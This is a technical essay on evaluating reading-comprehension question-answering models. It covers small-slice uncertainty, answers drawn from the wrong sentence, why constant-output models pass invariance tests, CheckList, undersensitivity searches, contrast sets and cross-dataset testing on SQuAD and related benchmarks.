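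*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how often the suggestions are right, using a model that detects objects in photos. The researchers showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 photos and asked them to describe where the model fails. Two programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, had assembled some of the sets by grouping similar errors, and the other sets contained random errors. The researchers then looked for new photos that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 points lower than on photos of the same object in general.

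Of the 136 descriptions they could check, 51% were correct. The share was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors, and only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted most of the photos were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photos fitted the student's description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for the two programs overall. The three students who saw the same set all described the same group for only a quarter of the programs' sets.

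Johnson and colleagues suspect that the programs pick the failures out of a group that the model usually handles well. Photos of broccoli on pizza, for example, may look like a weakness because the program gathered the ten that the model got wrong and left out the ninety it got right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) recommends treating the programs' groups as hypotheses and checking each one on all the examples that fit its description. The experiment used images, and groups of questions may be easier or harder to describe, but the selection works the same way for text.

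### How little a small group can show

A group that someone has searched for is often small. Suppose that it has 15 questions and the model gets about 70% of them right. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.70 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{15}} = 0.70 \pm 0.23,$$

or anything from 47% to 93%. (The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small groups, runs from 45% to 87%.) A model that reads these questions well and one that fails half of them could both have produced this result. Quadrupling the group only halves the margin.

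| Questions in the group | Margin at 70% correct |
|---|---|
| 15 | ±23 points |
| 50 | ±13 points |
| 100 | ±9 points |
| 500 | ±4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

The uncertainty in both groups' scores affects the difference between them. With 100 questions in each group, the difference has a margin of error of about 13 points. Sugawara and colleagues found that word matching was enough for 13 of 22 easy questions in SQuAD but only 5 of 23 hard ones. That difference is 37 points, with a margin of error of 27, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

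The formula is for exact match. For F1, it gives a margin that is slightly too wide, because scores vary less when partial credit is allowed. The margin is too narrow when several questions are about the same passage. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong, so 15 questions from three passages provide less information than 15 from different passages. Drawing whole passages at random, instead of single questions, corrects for this.

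Searching through many groups of questions will almost certainly turn up some that score badly by chance. A model with no weak spots that answers 70% of all questions correctly has a 5% chance of getting 7 or fewer right in a random group of 15. A developer who looks at 100 such groups should expect five to score 47% or less, at least 23 points below the model's average. Clustering programs are especially likely to return these low-scoring groups because they look for groups with many errors.

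*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) compares three standard corrections for this problem. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of groups. With 100 groups, 5% becomes 0.05%, and a group of 15 would count as a finding only if it contained 3 or fewer correct answers. This correction is so strict that it misses many real weaknesses. The other two, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and alpha-investing, are less strict. Two newer programs have their own safeguards. *CB-SLICE* (2026) gives very small groups less weight in its ranking, and *GH-ESD* (2025), which is for image models, checks whether errors become more frequent as examples fit the group's description more closely.

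The most reliable safeguard is fresh data. Developers can search for groups in one half of the test set and measure their scores in the other, untouched half. If too few questions in that half fit a group's description, they can write more. But even the fresh sample can be too small. Johnson and colleagues accepted a description if they had at least 15 matching photos and labelled no more than 40, which gives a margin of error of 14 to 23 points around a cut-off of 20. Some of their verdicts on individual descriptions must be wrong, though errors in both directions should partly cancel out in the overall 51%.

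### Right answers from the wrong sentence

A model can also get credit for an answer it took from the wrong sentence, because exact match and F1 compare words, not positions. Suppose the lighthouse passage had a fourth sentence saying that the harbour wall also dates from 1871. A model that answered "When did the lighthouse open?" with the date from that sentence would get full marks. SQuAD records where each reference answer starts, so developers can find correct answers that came from a different sentence and inspect them separately.

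Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SCOP*, made a similar distinction for language models that write their answers. They asked the models for the answer and the sentences that support it, and counted how often the answer was right but the sentences were not. One of their examples asks where the author of the play *Hannibal and Scipio* went to university. The passage says in one sentence that Thomas Nabbes wrote the play and in another that Thomas studied at Exeter College. A model could find "Exeter College" by looking for the words "educated at", without working out who wrote the play.

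They tested four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen2 with 72 billion. On questions that can be answered from a single sentence, 2.3% to 4.8% of all responses combined a right answer with the wrong sentence. On questions that require several sentences, the share was 12.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 18.3% for GPT-4o, 19.7% for Llama and 22.5% for Qwen2.

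These are shares of all responses, and the shares of correct answers are considerably larger. Qwen2 named exactly the right set of sentences for 31.6% of the questions that need several. Even if it answered all of those correctly, adding the 22.5% it answered correctly without the right sentences gives a total of at most 54.1%, so at least 42% of its correct answers came without the right sentences. The same calculation gives at least 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

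Not all of these answers come from shortcuts. Xiao and colleagues count a set of sentences as wrong if it has one too many or one too few, so a model that read the passage properly but also listed a harmless extra sentence falls into this group. Their reference sentences come partly from automatic methods, and when three people checked 50 examples from each dataset, all three accepted only 81% on average. Errors in the references could account for a good part of a figure like 18%. The sentences that a language model lists also aren't necessarily the ones its answer depends on, since the model may have used a shortcut and found the right sentences afterwards.

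Before the test, Xiao and colleagues removed every question that GPT-4o or Llama could answer without the passage, which left 3,196 of 37,023. This was a sensible precaution, but it doesn't mean the models had memorised over 90% of the answers. For questions whose answer was a span, the researchers put the right answer into the question, asked the models to confirm it, and kept the question only if both answered no. A model that always answered yes would therefore have eliminated all of these questions, whether or not it knew the answers.

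## Why a model that ignores its input passes invariance tests

In an invariance test, developers change a question or passage in a way that leaves the right answer the same, such as adding a typo to the question, and count a failure whenever the model's output changes. A model that ignores its input never fails because its output never changes, so a low failure rate doesn't by itself show that a model is robust.

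### A constant output cannot change

Let $x_i$ be a question with its passage, $x_i'$ the changed version, and $f$ the model. Over $n$ such pairs, the failure rate is

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) \neq f(x_i')\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs differ and 0 if they are the same. If the model returns the same output $k$ for every input, then $f(x_i) = f(x_i') = k$ for every pair, and $F = 0$. This is true whatever $k$ is and whatever the developers change, so running more invariance tests doesn't help.

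The formula doesn't include the right answer, so developers can run invariance tests on users' questions that nobody has answered by hand. For the same reason, the tests can't detect an output that is always wrong.

A partly collapsed model benefits too. Suppose a model gives the empty answer to a share $c$ of the questions, both before and after the change, and its other outputs change at a rate $r$. Its failure rate is then

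$$F = (1 - c)\,r.$$

With $r = 12\%$ and no collapse, the failure rate is 12%. If 60% of the outputs are constant and the rest still change 12% of the time, the failure rate falls to $0.4 \times 0.12 = 4.8\%$. The collapsed model looks more than twice as robust, although its remaining answers are just as fragile. It would also look better than a model with no collapse whose answers change only 6% of the time.

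The formula assumes that small changes to the input don't alter the constant outputs. This is realistic when the empty answer leads by a wide margin, such as the 10 points in the constant prediction for SQuAD 2.0, because a typo will rarely overturn such a lead. A typo can change an empty answer that wins narrowly, so the failure rate may rise for a while as a model drifts towards collapse, but it ends at zero.

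Counting only the questions to which the model first gave a non-empty answer would bring the 4.8% back to 12%, but it wouldn't help with a model that always returns the same word.

### What each kind of change can expose

A directional test makes a change that alters the right answer and checks whether the output follows. The table applies both kinds of test to the lighthouse passage and the question "Who designed the tower?", whose answer is "Ellen Marsh". The changes are:

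- a typo, "Who desinged the tower?"
- a paraphrase, "Who drew the plans for this building?"
- an irrelevant sentence, "Tom Reed baked bread in the village", at the end or the beginning of the passage
- another object in the question, "Who designed the bridge?", which makes the empty answer right
- another name in the passage, where "Clara Voss" replaces "Ellen Marsh" and becomes the right answer

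| Change | Always empty | First token of the passage | First name in the first sentence | Name nearest to the question's words | Only entity of the right type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Paraphrase | passes | passes | passes | exposed | passes |
| Sentence at the end | passes | passes | passes | passes | exposed |
| Sentence at the beginning | passes | exposed | exposed | passes | exposed |
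| Object in the question replaced | exposed | exposed | exposed | exposed | exposed |
| Answer in the passage replaced | exposed | exposed | exposed | passes | passes |

The always-empty rule always points to [CLS], so its output never changes. It therefore passes all four invariance tests and fails both directional ones. The first-token rule fails when a sentence is added to the beginning of the passage, because its output changes from "The" to "Tom".

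Some of the entries would change with a different example. The nearest-name rule would give a wrong answer if a typo changed the only word that the question and passage share, or if an added sentence repeated the question's words. Researchers use such sentences as attacks for this reason. The type rule would have passed if the added sentence had named no person.

Replacing the answer in the passage is easy to automate, and *Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions* (2023) cites several projects that did so for reading comprehension. But as the last row shows, a model can pass this test by picking the only person in the passage, or the name nearest to words from the question. Of the two directional tests, only changing the question exposes these shortcuts.

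A rule that always gives an empty answer can also pass a test that changes the question. The correct answer to the changed question, "Who designed the bridge?", is empty, so the rule gets full marks if the test scores only that question. The rule fails only if the test also requires the output to change or the original answer to be correct.

Which word the developers replace also matters. A model that returns the only person in the passage whenever the question's verb occurs there would fail on "Who designed the bridge?" It would pass on "Who rebuilt the tower?", because "rebuilt" isn't in the passage and so the model returns nothing. A good set of directional tests therefore replaces nouns in some questions and verbs in others.

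### Stable under typos, wrong on simple questions

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and a program for testing language models one ability at a time. Users go through a list of abilities, such as handling negation or the order of events, and write up to three types of test for each. The third type, besides invariance and directional tests, is the minimum functionality test, a set of simple examples with known answers.

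The researchers applied CheckList to a large BERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD, with an F1 of 93.2. The table shows some of the failure rates. The last column follows from the definitions, since each simple question has an answer in its passage.

| Test | Type | BERT | Always empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring letters swapped in the question | Invariance | 11.6% | 0% |
| Irrelevant sentence added to the passage | Invariance | 9.8% | 0% |
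| Comparisons: one person is younger than another; who is less young? | Known answer | 20.0% | 100% |
| Someone is an Indian accountant; what is her job? | Known answer | 49.4% | 100% |
| One person became a farmer before another; who did so last? | Known answer | 82.9% | 100% |
| One person is an editor and another an actor; who is not an actor? | Known answer | 100% | 100% |

The always-empty rule beats a model with an F1 of 93.2 on the two invariance tests, but it fails every simple question, which would alert developers at once. The simple questions also reveal weaknesses in the BERT model. When asked who is not an actor, BERT returned the actor, as a model would if it looked for the name next to "actor" and ignored "not".

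Ribeiro and colleagues list no directional tests for reading comprehension, but one of their templates works like one. Each passage says that one person is not a doctor and another is, and the question asks who the doctor is. When the doctor was a woman, the model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. With the sexes reversed, it was wrong only 3.2% of the time. It nearly always picked the man, whatever the passage said. A developer who had tested only male doctors would have seen the 3.2% failure rate and concluded that the model understands "not".

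Constant outputs also let three commercial services pass a fairness check. Ribeiro and colleagues tested paid sentiment analysis services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which label text as positive, negative or neutral. They filled a template with different groups of people, as in "I am a black woman", and all three services passed because they always answered neutral. That is a reasonable label for such a sentence, but a service that treats groups differently when a text expresses an opinion could pass the same check, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that passing doesn't show a system to be fair. In a related test on real tweets to airlines, swapping one person's name for another changed 2.4% of Microsoft's predictions, 9.1% of Amazon's and 15.1% of Google's.

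Tests with known answers don't take long to write. In a study with 18 participants, those who used CheckList's list of abilities and its templates wrote an average of 13.5 such tests in a two-hour session, with about 200 examples each. Those with neither averaged 5.8 tests, with about seven examples each.

Results from different test types should stay separate. *UKP-SQuARE* (Fang, Puerto and Gurevych, 2023) describes a teaching platform that runs CheckList on question answering models and displays how many test cases each model passed and failed. If a developer adds up such counts across test types, a model that ignores its input gets credit for every invariance case. With 500 invariance cases and 500 simple questions, a rule that always returns an empty answer would pass half the suite.

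### Searching for changes the model ignores

Undersensitivity means keeping the same output when the input has changed enough to require a different one. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues measured it in a model that answers questions about images (*Did the Model Understand the Question?*, 2018). In questions the model had answered correctly, they replaced the subject with an unrelated noun, such as "childhood" or "copyrights". The model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the altered questions. It also correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, and gave the same answer when asked how spherical they were.

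Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, searched for such failures systematically. They fine-tuned a large BERT model on SQuAD 2.0, so it had learned to give the empty answer. Starting from a question $x$ to which the model returned a span $\hat{y}$, their program looked for an altered question $x'$ that satisfied

$$P(\hat{y} \mid x') > P(\hat{y} \mid x).$$

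The model had to keep its answer and give it a higher probability than before. In one example, the question was what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack, and the model correctly returned "San Mateo" with a probability of 98%. When the program replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer", the probability rose to 99%.

The program replaced either words with others of the same part of speech (about 2,300 choices per part of speech) or names with others of the same type (about 5,100 per type). At each step it tried up to $\eta$ random replacements, kept the five most promising questions, and continued from those for up to $\rho$ steps. It stopped as soon as one altered question met the condition. The search ran the model at most $5\rho\eta$ times per question, or 160 times for the smallest search ($\eta = 32$, $\rho = 1$) and 7,680 for $\eta = 256$ and $\rho = 6$.

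With word swaps, even the smallest search succeeded on more than 60% of the questions, and larger ones reached 95%. With name swaps, the success rate was 54.7% at $\eta = 256$. These are worst-case rates, because a search succeeds if at least one of possibly thousands of altered questions keeps the answer. A 95% success rate therefore doesn't mean the model ignores 95% of changes.

Some of the altered questions were also faulty. Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful alterations of each kind.

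| Altered question | Word swaps | Name swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Valid: has a different answer or none | 51% | 84% |
| Ungrammatical | 10% | 6% |
| Makes no sense | 24% | 5% |
| Still has the same answer | 15% | 5% |

If only valid alterations count, the success rates fall to roughly $0.95 \times 0.51 = 48\%$ for words and $0.547 \times 0.84 = 46\%$ for names, and the large difference between the two methods disappears. Both figures may be too low, because the program stopped at the first success and might have found a valid question if it had continued. Nearly half of the questions tested can be altered so that the model's original answer no longer fits but the model still gives it.

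But the measure can't detect a model that always returns the empty answer. Welbl and colleagues exclude every question to which the model gives the empty answer, because altering an unanswerable question usually leaves it unanswerable. This is sensible for the model they studied, but it leaves no questions to attack if the model always returns the empty answer. A program would then report either an error rate of 0% or a division by zero.

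The exclusion may also make a model that has only partly collapsed look more robust than it is. The questions on which the search succeeded had an average original probability of 72.9%, compared with 83.8% for the others, so a model that gives the empty answer whenever it is unsure would remove many of its most vulnerable answers from the test.

### Fewer failures with the same overall score

Welbl and colleagues then trained models to resist these alterations. They added altered questions to the training data, labelled them with the empty answer, and minimised

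$$L_{\text{total}} = L(\Omega) + \lambda\, L(\Omega'),$$

where $\Omega$ is the ordinary data, $\Omega'$ the altered questions and $\lambda$ their weight, which was 0.25 for SQuAD 2.0. In data augmentation, they chose the alterations at random. In adversarial training, they searched for alterations that fooled the current model. The results for SQuAD 2.0 use name swaps with $\eta = 256$.

| Training | Successful alterations | F1, answerable | F1, unanswerable | F1, overall |
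|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.7% | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Data augmentation | 18.9% | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| Adversarial training | 28.3% | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

Data augmentation cut the successful alterations by two thirds and left the overall F1 unchanged at 76.5, but F1 fell by 4.9 points on answerable questions and rose by 4.7 on unanswerable ones. A model can produce this pattern by giving the empty answer more often, which would also make it harder to attack. The SQuAD 2.0 figures therefore can't show whether fewer alterations succeeded for this reason or because the model read better.

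Two other experiments suggest that the training did more than that. On NewsQA, augmentation reduced the share of successful alterations from 37.3% to 20.8%, and F1 rose by half a point on both answerable and unanswerable questions. Welbl and colleagues also trained models only on SQuAD 1.1 questions whose passage contains a single entity of the right type, then tested them on passages with several. All these questions have answers, so abstaining could only lower the score. With augmentation, F1 rose from 63.1 to 66.6 for people, from 58.2 to 65.6 for dates and from 48.0 to 58.9 for numbers. The augmented models evidently relied more on the question, but they still scored well below models trained without the bias, which reached 78 to 82.

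### Requiring right answers before and after the change

Developers can close these loopholes by pairing each invariance test with a directional test and counting only right answers. They start with $N$ answerable questions. Each original $x_i$ has the answer $a_i$. A version $u_i$ with a harmless change has the same answer, and a version $v_i$ with a meaningful change has a different answer $b_i$, which may be empty. The paired score is the share of questions for which the model gets all three right:

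$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = a_i\big]\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(u_i) = a_i\big]\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(v_i) = b_i\big].$$

The always-empty rule scores zero because it gets every original wrong. Every other constant output $k$ also scores zero, because to score it would have to equal both $a_i$ and $b_i$, which are different. The comparison should use exact match, because partial credit would reward a long answer that overlaps with both.

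Developers who have no directional versions can still require correct answers both before and after the harmless change. The always-empty rule also scores zero on this simpler measure if all the questions are answerable.

The measure also ranks partly collapsed models correctly. Suppose a model without collapse answers 80% of the original questions correctly, and 88% of those answers stay the same when a typo is added. It is right both times on $0.8 \times 0.88 = 70\%$ of the questions. A model that does equally well on 40% of the questions and returns nothing for the rest is right both times on only 28%, even though it fails the plain invariance test on 4.8% of the questions and the first model fails on 12%.

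Developers can divide the number of paired-test passes by the number of originals the model answered correctly, to separate reading ability from sensitivity to the change. This conditional score can mislead on its own. A nearly collapsed model might answer only 20 of 1,000 questions, get them all right and pass the paired test on 19. It would score 95% on the originals it got right but 1.9% on all questions. Developers who want the conditional score should also report the number of originals the model answered correctly, which is 20 in this example.

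Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) use a conditional score of this kind in *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*. They generated 4,200 football reports, each with a question such as who scored the farthest goal. In one report, Naomi Daniel "curled in" a goal from 26 metres and Amanda Collins scored from 23. A second version says Daniel "almost" curled it in, which makes Collins the right answer. A third version leaves out the sentence about Daniel, so the right answer is again Collins.

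The third version shows whether the model can handle football reports at all. If it finds Daniel in the original and Collins in the shortened report but still returns Daniel when she "almost" scored, unfamiliar text is an unlikely excuse. The score is therefore

$$\text{DICE} = \frac{\text{right on the original, the altered and the shortened report}}{\text{right on the original and the shortened report}}.$$

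The 12 models the researchers trained on SQuAD scored 76.9 to 94.4 F1 on its development set but only 8% to 29% on DICE. When a model failed on the altered report, it repeated the old answer 82% of the time. This points to undersensitivity, since a model confused by "almost" would more often have picked some other name. People answered correctly on 87% of a sample of 100 altered reports.

A model that always returns an empty answer has no DICE score because the denominator is zero. A model that returned the whole report would also be excluded, because Schlegel and colleagues accept an answer with extra words only if it stays within a short length limit.

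### Contrast sets and natural questions

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that people who know a dataset well should make small changes to its test questions by hand, usually so that the right answer changes. The original question and its variants form a contrast set, and a model gets credit for consistency only if it answers all of them correctly. A model that always gives the same output therefore scores zero for consistency on any set with two different answers.

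"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" presents contrast sets for ten datasets. One is Quoref, a span extraction dataset in which the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. An XLNet model had an F1 of 70.5 on the original questions and 55.4 on the altered ones. It answered every question correctly in 29.9% of the sets, where an answer counted as correct if its F1 was above 0.8. Writing the 700 altered questions took four people about 35 hours in total, or three minutes per question.

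A consistency of 29.9% sounds like strong evidence that the model ignores the changes, but any imperfect model loses points when it has to be right several times in a row. The Quoref sets have 2.7 members on average. If errors on different members were independent, and F1 were the share of correct answers, the expected consistency would be about

$$0.705 \times 0.554^{1.7} = 26\%.$$

The observed figure is slightly higher, so it is no sign of undersensitivity beyond what the lower score on altered questions already shows.

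The same calculation gives a different result for another task, in which a program must decide which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last four words belong to "talks". If they become "with great urgency", the phrase belongs to "demanded". The program was right on 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the variants, so consistency would be 30% if the errors were independent, but it was only 17.3%. A program that sticks to one answer produces this pattern, because being right on one sentence makes it wrong on the other. Developers can compare the two consistency figures for their own models without running more tests.

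Contrast sets usually contain altered text that no user wrote. Tang, Li and colleagues (2020) wanted natural text, so they built *DuReaderrobust*, a Chinese dataset of passages and questions from Baidu's search engine. One part has about 1,200 paraphrased questions, and another has about 800 questions whose passage contains a tempting wrong answer. For example, one passage gives the times it takes to walk and to drive three kilometres. Linguists changed a question about walking to one about driving, so the sentence about walking still shares many words with the new question.

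Tang and colleagues report how often a model answers a paraphrase differently from the original, and how often it answers the paraphrase correctly.

| Model | Answer differs | Exact match, paraphrases | F1, paraphrases | Exact match, tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller version | 22.7% | 53.3 | 69.3 | 16.8 |
| ERNIE, smaller version | 19.9% | 58.1 | 73.9 | 17.3 |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 16.4% | 55.2 | 75.2 | 28.2 |
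| Always the same output | 0% | close to 0 | close to 0 | close to 0 |

The last row is not in their paper but follows from the definitions. By the first column alone, a constant output would be the best of the four. Even among models that have not collapsed, fewer changes in the output don't guarantee more right answers. RoBERTa's answers differ less often than those of ERNIE (an encoder from Baidu), yet ERNIE has the higher exact match on the paraphrases.

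### When the test questions are flawed

A low score on altered questions may mean that the questions are bad. A supposed paraphrase can change the meaning, and a change meant to alter the meaning can leave the answer the same. In the check by Welbl and colleagues, 15% of word swaps left the answer the same. A perfect reader would rightly keep the old answer to these questions and be marked wrong. These swaps account for about 14 points of the 95% success rate.

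However, that check probably overstates how common such flaws are among random alterations. The search selected questions to which the model gave the old answer, and the model is especially likely to give that answer when it is still correct. Developers who alter questions at random should inspect a sample of their own altered questions, taken before they run the model.

Flawed questions don't raise the score of a constant output on the paired test. If 16% of the directional versions had the wrong reference answer, a perfect reader would score 84% and the always-empty rule would still score zero. The flaws could therefore explain some of the errors of a model that scores 60%, but they can't explain a score near zero.

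Choosing questions because a particular model fails on them is another source of bias. Tang and colleagues selected half of their paraphrases because they changed the answer of ERNIE or RoBERTa, and kept questions with a tempting wrong answer only if one of the two models gave that answer. This selection partly explains the two models' low scores. BERT was not used in the selection and still had an exact match score of only 16.8, so the questions are hard for other models too. Because of this bias, Gardner and colleagues advise against having a model in the loop.

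Having people answer the questions is the best way to judge how much of a low score is due to the questions themselves. On Quoref, team members who had not written the altered questions scored 95.2 F1 on the originals and 88.4 on the variants, a drop of 6.8 points. The model dropped 15.1 points, so perhaps half of its drop reflects harder or noisier questions. On Tang and colleagues' whole challenge set, which also includes questions from unfamiliar fields, people scored 86.4 F1, 3.3 points below their score on the ordinary test set. RoBERTa fell by 21.3 points, from 84.2 to 62.8, so flawed questions can explain only a small part of its drop.

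## Testing on questions collected in another way

Questions that other people collected under different instructions can expose shortcuts nobody has thought of, whereas altered questions start from one dataset and expose only the shortcuts their writers had in mind.

An ordinary held-out test set rarely does this. Its makers usually collect one large set of questions and split it, so the training and test parts share the same instructions, kind of passage and habits of phrasing. Writing new questions doesn't help if the procedure stays the same. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, repeated the collection of SQuAD 1.1 on 48 new Wikipedia articles and ran over 100 existing models on the result. The F1 scores differed from the originals by only 1.5 points on average.

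Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, found that 85% of the SQuAD 2.0 training questions containing "n't" are unanswerable, as are 89% of those containing "never". In the four other datasets they examined, the shares ranged from 6% to 48%. They then negated the test questions, turning "Who was the Norse leader" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader", and measured how often a BERT model trained on the same dataset still gave the original answer. The Natural Questions model's F1 against the original answers fell only from 73.5 to 68.9. The SQuAD model's F1 on the negated questions was 2.0. (This figure must cover answerable questions only, since empty answers to the rest would have raised it to about 50.) Sen and Saffari attribute the SQuAD result to the pattern in its training data. A model could score just as low without understanding negation, by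 returning no answer whenever a question contains "n't".

### Questions asked before anyone has seen the passage

The crowdworkers who wrote the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 could see the paragraph and were told to include a tempting wrong answer. The questions in Natural Questions are queries that people typed into Google before any annotator had chosen a page for them. For NewsQA, one group of workers wrote questions from a headline and a summary, and a second group looked for the answers in the article.

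A worker reading the lighthouse passage might write "Who rebuilt the lamp room?" Someone planning a visit might ask "How tall is the tower?" or "When did the lighthouse close?" The passage contains no height, so a model can leave the tower question unanswered just by checking for an answer of the right type. The question about closing is harder because the passage happens to contain two dates. Natural unanswerable questions are therefore a mix of easy and hard ones, and they lack the traces a writer leaves when deliberately making a question unanswerable.

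A high score on one kind of unanswerable question doesn't guarantee a high score on another. Tran, Do and colleagues note in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) that models had overtaken people on the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 but still had trouble with natural ones. They cite a 2021 study by Asai and Choi for the trouble with natural questions.

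### A SQuAD model on single sentences

A model that has learned when to abstain on SQuAD 2.0 can still answer almost every question in another dataset. Sulem and colleagues tested this with very simple questions about when or where an event in a single sentence happened. They started from a corpus in which annotators had marked events with their times and places, edited sentences by hand to make some questions unanswerable, and checked every question.

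The test has 238 answerable questions, such as when the woman lost her seat, given the sentence "She lost her seat in the 1997 election." Another 250 are unanswerable, but the sentence contains an entity of the right type that could be mistaken for the answer. An example is where she lost her seat, if the sentence also mentions a trip to Mexico. The remaining 246 are unanswerable and the sentence has no such entity, as with the date of an arrest, given "He was arrested for his crimes."

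All scores are F1. The first column is for a large BERT model trained only on SQuAD 2.0. The researchers first trained the other two models on MNLI, a set of 392,702 sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

| Test questions | SQuAD 2.0 only | MNLI first, three labels | MNLI first, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 development set | 80.96 | 81.92 | 82.60 |
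| Answerable | 68.75 | 71.68 | 78.13 |
| Unanswerable, tempting entity | 20.80 | 46.40 | 26.00 |
| Unanswerable, no such entity | 28.46 | 75.61 | 47.15 |

(The 68.75 comes from Sulem and colleagues' poster and slides. A version of their paper has 62.39 instead, with the same figures for unanswerable questions.)

The SQuAD model correctly abstained on only 52 of the 250 questions with a tempting entity and 70 of the 246 without one. Its average F1 over all 734 questions is about 39, while the always-empty rule would score 68. The model returned a span for 176 of the 246 questions without a tempting entity, although even the crude rule of returning the only entity of the right type would have left all 246 unanswered.

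The threshold could explain part of the failure, since the team had tuned it on SQuAD 2.0 paragraphs. Scores for the empty answer may be systematically lower on single sentences. Developers can check this by tuning a new threshold on some of the new questions and testing it on the rest. If the model then abstains on the unanswerable questions and still answers the answerable ones, it could already distinguish them before the threshold changed.

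The two models that were first trained on MNLI show how a held-out set can mislead developers. The two-label version was trained on the same sentence pairs as the three-label version, but only to distinguish contradictions from everything else. It did slightly better on the SQuAD 2.0 development set, though not significantly. On the new questions without a tempting entity, it abstained correctly 47% of the time, compared with 76% for the three-label version. A developer who chose by the development score would have picked the model that is much worse at abstaining. The three-label version's advantage probably comes from the "neutral" label, which plays a similar role to the empty answer.

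### From one dataset to another

Sen and Saffari trained the smaller BERT on each of five datasets and tested every model on all five. They converted the data to the SQuAD 2.0 format and kept or added unanswerable questions. Besides the datasets already mentioned, they used TriviaQA, whose questions come from quiz websites, and QuAC, in which one crowdworker questions another about a Wikipedia article. The table shows overall F1.

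| Trained on | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 60.1 |

On every test set, the model trained on that dataset scores highest, by 12 to 25 points. Models trained on other datasets score up to 53.5 on SQuAD, from which Sen and Saffari infer that it is one of the easier test sets. However, the always-empty rule scores 50.1 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set, so the best of these four models leads it by only 3.4 points, and two score below it. On QuAC, four models with different training score suspiciously close together, between 20.2 and 21.6, as they would if about a fifth of the questions were unanswerable and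 all four mostly abstained. Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions would show whether this happened, but the paper gives only overall scores.

Testing on a new dataset also can't expose a shortcut that still works there. Sen and Saffari counted how many of the five models answered each question correctly and compared this with the share of the question's words that also occur in the passage. When more words overlapped, more models got answerable questions right, and fewer recognised unanswerable ones. The models seem to have learned word matching from all five datasets, so testing a model trained on one dataset on another wouldn't reveal it unless the results were broken down this way.

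### Damaged questions, passages and labels

Sen and Saffari also ran the same models on altered test inputs. Shuffling the sentences of each passage lowered the SQuAD model's F1 only from 75.6 to 70.5, so this model can't depend much on the answer's position in the passage. The drop was larger on TriviaQA, from 58.7 to 38.7. TriviaQA passages average 746 words, compared with 120 in SQuAD.

When Sen and Saffari cut each question down to its first word, the SQuAD model's F1 was 22.8. When they removed the question completely, it rose to 49.5. They present this as 65% of the normal score, but explain that the rise comes mainly from unanswerable questions. A rule that always returns an empty answer scores slightly higher than 49.5, and an empty answer is a sensible response to a missing question, so the result is not evidence that the model can find answers without a question.

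In another experiment they replaced the answers to 10%, 50% or 90% of the answerable training questions with random strings from the same passage. They left the unanswerable questions unchanged. F1 on answerable test questions changed as follows.

| Random labels | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 46.8 | 70.6 | 20.3 | 56.3 |
| 10% | 77.1 | 36.6 | 68.1 | 16.4 | 50.8 |
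| 50% | 73.9 | 10.9 | 60.5 | 1.8 | 30.2 |
| 90% | 32.1 | 0.0 | 19.4 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

When 90% of the labels for SQuAD's answerable training questions are random, a model still gets about 8,700 correct examples, and the random labels are spread so thinly over the passage that no wrong span gets much support. This could explain how the model reaches 32.1, which Sen and Saffari suspect is possible only if many test questions are trivial.

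The scores near zero look like a collapse to the empty answer. Suppose a model judges that a question is answerable with probability $q$. With 90% random labels, the correct span should get a probability of about $0.1q$ and the empty answer $1-q$, so the span wins only if

$$0.1q > 1 - q, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > 0.91.$$

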